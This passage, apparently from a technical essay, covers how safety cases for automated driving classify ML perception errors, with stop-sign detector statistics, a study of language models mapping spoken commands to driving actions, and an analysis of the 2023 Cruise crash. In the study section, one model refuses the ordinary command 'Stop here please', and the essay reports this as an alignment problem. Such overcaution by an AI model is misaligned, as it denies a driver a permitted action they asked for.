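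AMLAS also groups the two cases at first, recording both in the erroneous behaviour log. It counts a security requirement as an ML safety requirement only if the requirement influences how safety-critical the output is, which it does here. EASA categorises inputs by their relation to the operating domain, so identical images would normally fall in the same category.

Under the ISO standards, classification depends more on the cause. The worn sign is a triggering condition for a functional insufficiency. A broken camera that produced the same image would be a malfunction under ISO 26262. For security, *Organization of machine learning based product development* recommends a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, alongside the two safety standards. UL 4600 groups sensing with the autonomy functions, whereas SCSC found cyber security in the draft's section on dependability.

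Sorting by effect is enough for designing the car's response, since the car sees the same image in both cases, but not for estimating how often the error will occur. Engineers can count worn signs on the roads and use the count in a probability calculation. An attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and repeat a method that works, so a rate measured on ordinary roads would not apply. A team that classifies only by effect could therefore wrongly apply a valid estimate for worn signs to painted ones.

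### Late outputs

Balduzzi and colleagues' list for the landing system most clearly treats lateness as a kind of output failure. The UL 4600 draft includes timing among the considerations for autonomy functions. In AMLAS, lateness can breach a safety requirement allocated to the component. Smith and colleagues do not mention lateness.

None of the three stop-sign limits sets a deadline for delivering the result. A detector that labelled every frame correctly but took three seconds to deliver each result would satisfy all of them. At 30 mph, the car would travel 40 m in that time, so the detection of a sign in an image taken from 80 m away would reach the object database when the car was 40 m from the sign.

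An engineer can fit output 7 into the NASA Ames scheme by checking the output at a deadline, the last moment when the car can still brake. The detector has reported nothing by then, so its output at that moment is a miss. This check classifies the output, but the evidence has to come from timing tests on the car's own computer. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a worst-case execution time that must stay within its limit in every test scenario.

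Lateness can also force a change of model. If the car's computer is too slow for a large network, the team may have to use a smaller one, which could miss more signs. The team then has to repeat both the accuracy and timing tests. A team that classifies lateness only as a hardware problem might test the large model for accuracy and the small one for speed, without checking that either model passes both tests.

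### What counts as an error or a failure

"Error" has different meanings in ML and dependability, but Smith and colleagues note that the two coincide for outputs that fail a requirement. Before applying a limit, Hawkins uses "failure" more loosely, for any case where the system does not correctly identify a sign's type and position.

Output 1 is therefore an error for Smith and colleagues, a failure in Hawkins's broad sense, an AI error under ISO/PAS 8800, and probably not a failure condition under EASA's procedure. These classifications describe the same event, and engineers who define their terms would probably do the same work whichever classification they used.

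These terms matter when someone attaches a number to them. Suppose a car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and photographs each one 60 times on the approach. A detector that just meets the 95% limit misses the sign in 300 of the 6,000 frames. If a contract limits "failures per 1,000 miles", the supplier might count only signs that the detector never finds and report none, while the carmaker might count all 300 missed frames. Hawkins's example starts with missed signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a percentage of frames, so readers need to check the unit as carefully as the term.

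### Spoken commands to a language model

The eight outputs all come from a component that labels images. Language models that turn spoken commands into driving actions produce some outputs that are harder to classify. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, the open-source Talk2Drive, in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. In Talk2Drive, a speech-recognition program transcribes the driver's words, and a language model then selects a script that controls the vehicle.

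The researchers tested each of four models by speaking the same 30 commands to a laptop, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They measured the delays and compared the chosen scripts with a simple set of keyword rules.

| Model | Average total delay | Longest total delay | Agreement with the keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
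| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | At least 17.5 s | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

The agreement figures measure agreement with the keyword rules, not accuracy, as Feakins and colleagues stress. For "Please speed up" on a highway, the rules select a move to the left lane, and all four models made the same choice, but the driver might have wanted only to go faster. None of the five documents can classify such an output until someone decides what the command should mean.

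Feakins and colleagues place the delays under ISO 21448, as functional insufficiencies. This agrees with the table's entry for output 7, but a late command can cause a different kind of harm. A late stop-sign detection leaves the car without information it needed, whereas a late lane change still happens, when the traffic may have changed completely since the driver asked for it. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.4 km in 105 seconds. "Late acquisition" describes only the wait, not the unwanted manoeuvre that follows. An engineer should record the two as separate hazards, because a faster computer shortens the wait, while an expiry time on each command prevents the manoeuvre.

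The researchers conclude that models which reason at length before answering are "entirely unsuitable" for automotive contexts. They measured one such model in one configuration and abandoned tests of another because it was too slow. All four models in the table are now out of date. The experiment set out to show that these delays can occur in a working system, and it did, but the results cannot rule out faster models.

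The other main finding concerns *value alignment*, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as agreement between a system's behaviour, human values and what people intend the system to do. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the other three models chose to stop. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as an alignment problem and say that ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment in only a few short sections. The draft's contents list (ISO, 2024) has one heading on "alignment of intention", in an annex that sets no requirements.

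The refusal fits each of the five documents awkwardly:

- In the NASA Ames scheme, it is an error if the reference is the driver's intention. If the reference is whatever the model's training rewarded, a refusal could count as optimal, and therefore as accurate and hazardous.
- A UL 4600 ontology of driving actions would need an extra entry for declining to act.
- Under AMLAS, it could count as a missed command, but the carmaker has no access to the training data that the method requires engineers to specify and check.
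- Under ISO/PAS 8800, it could be a problem of value alignment, an ordinary functional insufficiency, or both.
- In EASA's terms, it resembles a function lost with a warning, because the model announces that it will not help.

The EASA comparison seems the most useful for judging severity. A driver who hears the refusal can brake, but the warning is of little value to a passenger without controls. The comparison does not help to find the cause, however. In Feakins and colleagues' safety argument, a single hazardous event, delayed steering, can result from either latency or misalignment. Latency calls for measures such as faster computing, while misalignment calls for a different model, further training or restrictions on the model's behaviour. An engineer who recorded both only as "no timely response" would lose this distinction.

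Some outputs were wrong for a reason outside the language model. In the Claude run, the speech-recognition program returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system selected a move to the left lane. The model should presumably have asked the driver to repeat the command instead of choosing a manoeuvre without any instruction. The fault therefore needs two entries, one for the empty transcript and one for the uninstructed manoeuvre.

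In the Gemini run, the program transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", and the model still chose to stop. Stopping matches both the driver's intention and the keyword rules, so the output would pass a test against either. Smith and colleagues would assign it no mode, because stopping was safe. UL 4600's prompt about right answers for the wrong reasons comes closest to covering this case, but testers could detect the error only if they kept the transcripts as well as the chosen actions.

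## Choose the distinctions a safety argument needs

The five documents contain more distinctions than one safety case can use, and each one requires more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one stop sign in 10,000, testers need to run it on about 30,000 signs without a miss. If the team sets that limit for day and night separately, it needs about 30,000 signs for each.

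A safety argument needs a distinction if merging its two sides would change a claim, the evidence for that claim, a protective measure or an acceptance number. Otherwise, the argument can leave the distinction out. The answer depends on the system, so each team has to apply this test to its own design. A distinction that the argument doesn't need may still belong on a list of prompts like UL 4600's.

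| Distinction | What merging would change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Miss or false alarm | Claims, acceptance numbers and protective measures | Passes |
| Accurate or inaccurate, where both are hazardous | Evidence and protective measures | Passes |
| Inside or outside the operating domain | Claims and protective measures, if the car can recognize the boundary | Passes in some systems |
| Broken or insufficient | Evidence and acceptance numbers | Passes |
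| Expected or unexpected | Nothing, apart from one claim about unlisted hazards | Fails |
| Independent or clustered errors | Acceptance numbers, evidence and protective measures | Passes where the system combines several outputs |

### Reasons for and against the verdicts

Suppose three independent sensors each miss 1% of stop signs and report a sign at 1% of places that have none. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports a sign, it misses one sign in a million but brakes wrongly at 3% of empty places. If it brakes only when all three agree, the two figures swap. Both designs have the same total error rate, so a safety case that merged misses with false alarms would give no basis for choosing between them. A combined score such as average precision has a similar defect.

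It is not always clear what counts as a "miss." A detector that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign has missed the first and falsely reported the second. A detection can also come too late to prevent a collision but still reduce its speed, so Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor first detects an obstacle, not just whether it passes a threshold. Engineers could record this distance for stop signs too, as long as they count false alarms separately.

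The distinction between accurate and inaccurate outputs matters because improving accuracy does not remove a hazard that accurate outputs cause. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, fed the open-source driving software Apollo a list of surrounding objects that contained deliberate errors. In one simulated test, with a pedestrian in the road, the car failed even when the errors were small or absent. The weakness was in the decision software, so a better detector would not have prevented the failure. The objection to this distinction is that whether an output is accurate depends on the reference used to judge it. Once engineers write a requirement to ignore stop signs on passing lorries, output 5 becomes an ordinary false alarm. A safety case can deal with this by including a claim that the requirements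 are right, without labelling individual outputs "accurate but hazardous".

The operating domain's boundary matters when the car can detect that an input is outside it and respond differently. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection could trigger a safe response by the vehicle. The safety argument can therefore make a separate claim about such images, with its own tests. A foreign sign in good light would pass the same check, and the car would treat it like any other sign. Classifying that sign as "outside the domain" wouldn't change the car's behavior, and could do harm if the team stopped counting such errors.

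The same software usually has to deal with both faults and insufficiencies, and redundant sensors help with either, which is one reason to merge the two categories. But even the single framework that Werling and colleagues prefer uses different evidence for each. In a simplified example, the car must not hit a vehicle that has stopped partly across its lane. The system may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million such encounters, and the engineers estimate its sensing performance statistically. They set no comparable limit for programming mistakes and instead follow the measures that ISO 26262 prescribes for the relevant integrity level, such as automated code analysis and tests that execute every branch of the program. Merging the two categories would either leave the sensors without a maximum failure rate or require one for programming mistakes, whose rate nobody knows how to measure well.

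Distinguishing expected from unexpected outputs adds only one claim to a safety argument, covering all the hazards that nobody has listed, because any output that engineers can list in advance is already expected. This holds even though Smith and colleagues recommend prevention for expected outputs and runtime detection for unexpected ones. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) include such a residual claim in their template for connecting perception errors to crashes. They suggest basing it on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% unaccounted for. This evidence is weak because it is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile, and it comes from human drivers, who may crash in different ways. Including the claim is still better than omitting it, because a reviewer can see and challenge it.

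### Three detectors that meet the same limit

Hawkins's limit allows the detector to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of ten misses in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Another detector might miss one sign in 20 in every frame and find the rest every time. Ten misses in a row then occur at 5% of signs. Both detectors find signs in 95% of frames.

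Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one sign in ten is hard to see, perhaps because of fog, and the detector misses it in 41% of frames. It misses the others in 1% of frames, so the overall rate is still 5%. Suppose also that each approach lasts 60 frames, that the car meets a stop sign every ten miles, and that misses at any one sign are independent. For a miss rate *p* that is not too high, the chance of at least ten misses in a row during an approach is approximately

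*p*¹⁰ × (1 + 50 × (1 − *p*)),

because such a run can begin at the first frame or after a detection in any of the next 50.

| Pattern of misses | Share of frames missed | Chance of ten in a row at a sign | Average distance between such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of frames at every sign | 5% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 2 trillion miles |
| 41% of frames at one sign in ten, 1% at the rest | 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24,000 miles |
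| Every frame at one sign in 20 | 5% | 0.05 | 200 miles |

How many consecutive misses a system can tolerate depends on its design. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stationary vehicle. Its tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The acceptance number for this car should therefore apply to runs of 14 misses. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 5%, the probability of 14 in a row would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That figure is implausibly small, because almost any shared cause of misses, such as glare or an unusual paint colour, would be more likely.

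Clustering also affects which protective measures work. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reports a test of a monitor that checks whether the reported positions of objects are plausible. In one scenario, the checks caught more than 95% of brief injected position errors above 0.4 m. When the researchers injected errors more often, the errors lasted for several frames and the checks caught fewer. A team whose errors persist would probably do better to compare the detector with another sensor than with its own earlier outputs.

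The distinction matters less if a single wrong output is enough to cause harm, because the average number of harmful outputs is then the same whether they occur in clusters or separately.

### Evidence about real errors

Published tests rarely report how long a detector's misses last, and the available evidence is mixed. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes detectors that often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved. Tracking software can often follow the object through the gap, which suggests that many of these misses are brief.

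Longer runs of wrong frames appear in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), which tests a system that recognizes roadworks. The system's advisory start time was off by a median of 39 frames (1.3 seconds) and an average of 81 (2.7 seconds), and its work zone entry time was off by an average of 142 frames. Every frame between the true and reported times is wrong, so these errors come in runs of dozens. They are only a rough guide to how long a detector might miss a stop sign, because the system reports a state that lasts for many frames and human annotators also disagree about where a work zone begins.

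The cause of an error may be a better guide. Salay and colleagues consider a car that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic while waiting to turn left. If rain or snow interferes with the sensors, they treat the errors in successive frames as independent. If the oncoming car's surface reflects badly, the errors are not independent because the problem continues from frame to frame. They therefore use a different formula for each condition to extend single-frame results to sequences. Their treatment of rain seems optimistic for a camera, since a drop on the lens can stay there for many frames.

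Piazzoni and colleagues simulated how clustering affects a car's behaviour as it approaches another vehicle and follows it to a red light. They varied how often the vehicle disappeared from the list of objects and how long it stayed missing, with at least 30 runs for each setting. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short.

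The result was the opposite when a pedestrian crossed the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to match them to earlier frames and treated them as a new object. As the probability of a failed match approached 0.5, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. Many short interruptions were worse here than a few long ones had been behind the other vehicle. A limit on the longest gap is therefore suitable for a stop sign, which stays still, but a pedestrian detector also needs a limit on how often tracking breaks.

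### A short argument for the detector

The argument below uses the distinctions that passed and a residual claim. Its top claim is that the stop-sign function keeps the risks of running a stop sign and of braking for no reason within the vehicle's limits. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The limits in claims 2 and 3 are strict enough. The evidence is a set of simulated drives with a detector that only just meets them, including drives past signs on lorries and signs for other lanes.
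2. Inside the operating domain, the detector delivers at least three correct detections before the last moment for braking at all but one stop sign in 10,000. Testers replay recorded approaches on the car's own computer and count the results by sign.
3. The car brakes for a sign that does not exist, or does not apply to it, at most once in 1,000 hours. The evidence is about 3,000 hours of driving without such an event.
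4. If fog becomes denser than the domain allows, the car recognizes this and stops safely. The evidence comes from tests of the fog check, not of the detector.
5. Hardware and software faults do not undermine claims 2 to 4. The evidence is the work that ISO 26262 requires, including error-correcting memory.
6. Hazards that nobody has listed add no more than an agreed share of the risk. The evidence is the vehicle's hazard analysis and a record of surprises in service.

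Late and misplaced detections do not need claims of their own. A detection does not count towards claim 2 if it arrives too late or places the sign more than 1.2 m from its true position. If a misplaced detection makes the car brake for a sign meant for other traffic, it counts against claim 3. The car cannot recognize foreign signs, so they fall under claim 6 unless the team restricts where the car may drive.

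Claim 2 depends on how common each condition is. Salay and colleagues divide the conditions into groups that do not overlap and add up the results:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss in condition *j*) × P(condition *j*).

If 1% of approaches are foggy, the team could allow one missed sign in 200 in fog and one in 20,000 otherwise. The total is 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.00005, or just under one in 10,000. To show both rates at the same confidence as before, testers need the detector to find about 600 foggy signs and 60,000 others without a miss, twice as many as for the single limit. But separate limits let the team calculate the effect of a change in weather. With fog on 2% of approaches, the total rises to about 1.5 in 10,000 and the detector no longer meets the claim.

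In either case, a hundred approaches to the same sign in the same weather count for little more than one.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can begin by looking for events that fit two categories, such as a worn sign in fog, because such overlaps distort the total risk. Salay and colleagues move the overlap out of both categories and into its own. This method is exact but becomes unwieldy, because ten overlapping conditions could produce 1,023 combinations. A simpler rule is to put the conditions in a fixed order and assign each event to the first one that applies.

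Errors can also change category after they are recorded. Suppose testers record three misses in 30,000 approaches, and the team later decides that two of them happened in fog that was outside the domain. The miss rate falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 30,000, although the car has not changed. Reclassifying the misses may be justified if the team defined the boundary beforehand and measured the fog at the time. But the two misses then become evidence about claim 4, and they count against it if the car failed to recognize the fog. The reviewer should therefore see each reclassified error's original category, its new category, and the claim it now affects.

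Every rate needs a denominator, such as frames, signs, miles or hours. The reviewer also has to know what testers counted as an error. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), testers may count one missed frame in the middle of a track as a false negative, or ignore it if they can show it is irrelevant to the driving task. Testers also have to choose a time for each detection. Output 7 will look like a success unless they use the time when the result became available to the next component.

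Finally, each category needs an owner. Hawkins's example leaves hardware failures to be "addressed elsewhere", which is reasonable in an illustration. In a real safety case, the reviewer should ask which document addresses them and who is responsible for it, then check that the document covers this detector on this computer.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the redactions are heavy and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the published timelines and is more critical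 of the car's design.

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. The pedestrian, who was crossing against her signal, walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its collision detection system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the pedestrian underneath.

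Exponent confirms that one component, the prediction model, used deep learning to forecast where objects would go. Perception, which detects and tracks objects, was very probably learned too, but Cruise redacted most of its description, and the public analysis does not establish this. The collision detection system compared several streams of data with a changing threshold, and nothing in the published description indicates that it was learned. The wrong output that led directly to the dragging may therefore have come from conventional software that had received a wrong position from perception. A safety case limited to the ML components could have missed the connection between these two errors.

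The distinctions that passed the test help describe what happened. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and Koopman concludes that engineers have to account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The map error is harder to classify. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. That resembles a systematic fault, even though the program ran as written.

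The prediction model produced an output that was accurate but arguably hazardous. While the pedestrian was crossing the taxi's lane, the model predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived. She was, so the prediction would have passed a test against what she did next. But the taxi gained about 8 mph while she was in its path, and Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

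The taxi tracked her consistently for about 36 seconds, until roughly two seconds before impact, and then only intermittently. After the impact it never classified or tracked her again, although a camera had her legs in view for the remaining 8.8 seconds. Overall, it tracked her for about 77% of the encounter, and nearly all the misses were clustered in the last 11 seconds, when she was in the most danger.

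Before impact, the software sometimes classified her as a pedestrian and sometimes as an unknown object. Exponent says this did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision response treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. The distinction between a frontal and a side impact, however, determined whether the taxi stayed where it was.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes that it might not have, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, when the taxi was about 23 m from the point of impact, so Koopman's view that the taxi could have stopped in time seems better supported.

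### Would the five documents have helped?

Cruise's engineers needed to ask what the taxi would do after a collision if it was wrong about the person's position. EASA's procedure leads to this question most directly. "Locate the impact" would be one of the functions to assess, and a wrong location without a warning could make the vehicle drive over someone. Engineers could identify this danger without first imagining the Nissan's part in the accident. Cruise may have done a similar analysis, but readers can't tell because the published report withholds the tables on collision response.

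UL 4600 also gives engineers a fair chance of reaching the question, because its scope includes the collision detection system and the map, whether or not they were learned. Engineers could have reached it by tracing how each stage contributes to hazards, but they would have had to take the scenario seriously. Koopman reports that, after the crash, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

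Engineers using ISO/PAS 8800 would look for triggering conditions. The area close to the bumper is an obvious candidate, because the vehicle's own body blocks the view of some sensors. Exponent found that, just before impact, the pedestrian was largely hidden from the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. A search for triggering conditions could have revealed that the taxi might lose track of a person at close range. The engineers would still have needed the vehicle's hazard analysis to connect that with the taxi driving away.

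Users of AMLAS depend on the same hazard analysis. If it included the car moving with a person underneath, they could set a limit on position errors after contact. Otherwise they would probably set limits only for pedestrians ahead of the car, and a detector could meet all of those limits and still lose track of someone under the car.

The NASA Ames modes also start from a known hazard, so they would not have identified the missing one. But Smith and colleagues' advice to use runtime safeguards against surprises looks sound here. The taxi stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates, which triggered a general check on its ability to drive. Koopman cites an estimate that it could otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. The check limited the harm without any information about a pedestrian, but it came too late to prevent the harm.

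These judgements benefit from hindsight, and a measure that works for any kind of error may be more useful than a better classification. Koopman suggests that a vehicle should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. A stationary taxi can block traffic or emergency vehicles, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's taxis did both, but waiting a few seconds after a collision seems to add little to that problem.

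The reviewer's checks also apply to Cruise's response to the crash. The company first logged it as a minor collision, then raised it to the most serious level about two hours later. A good record should preserve that correction. Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". A reviewer would ask how many miles the word "rare" was based on, and whether anyone had called this situation an edge case before the crash.

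Ownership is the hardest check for an outsider to apply. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. But with a correct map, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was even after mistaking the impact for a side collision, so the dragging required both errors. If a safety case has separate owners for perception, collision detection and the map, someone also has to be responsible for the pull-over manoeuvre that relies on all three.
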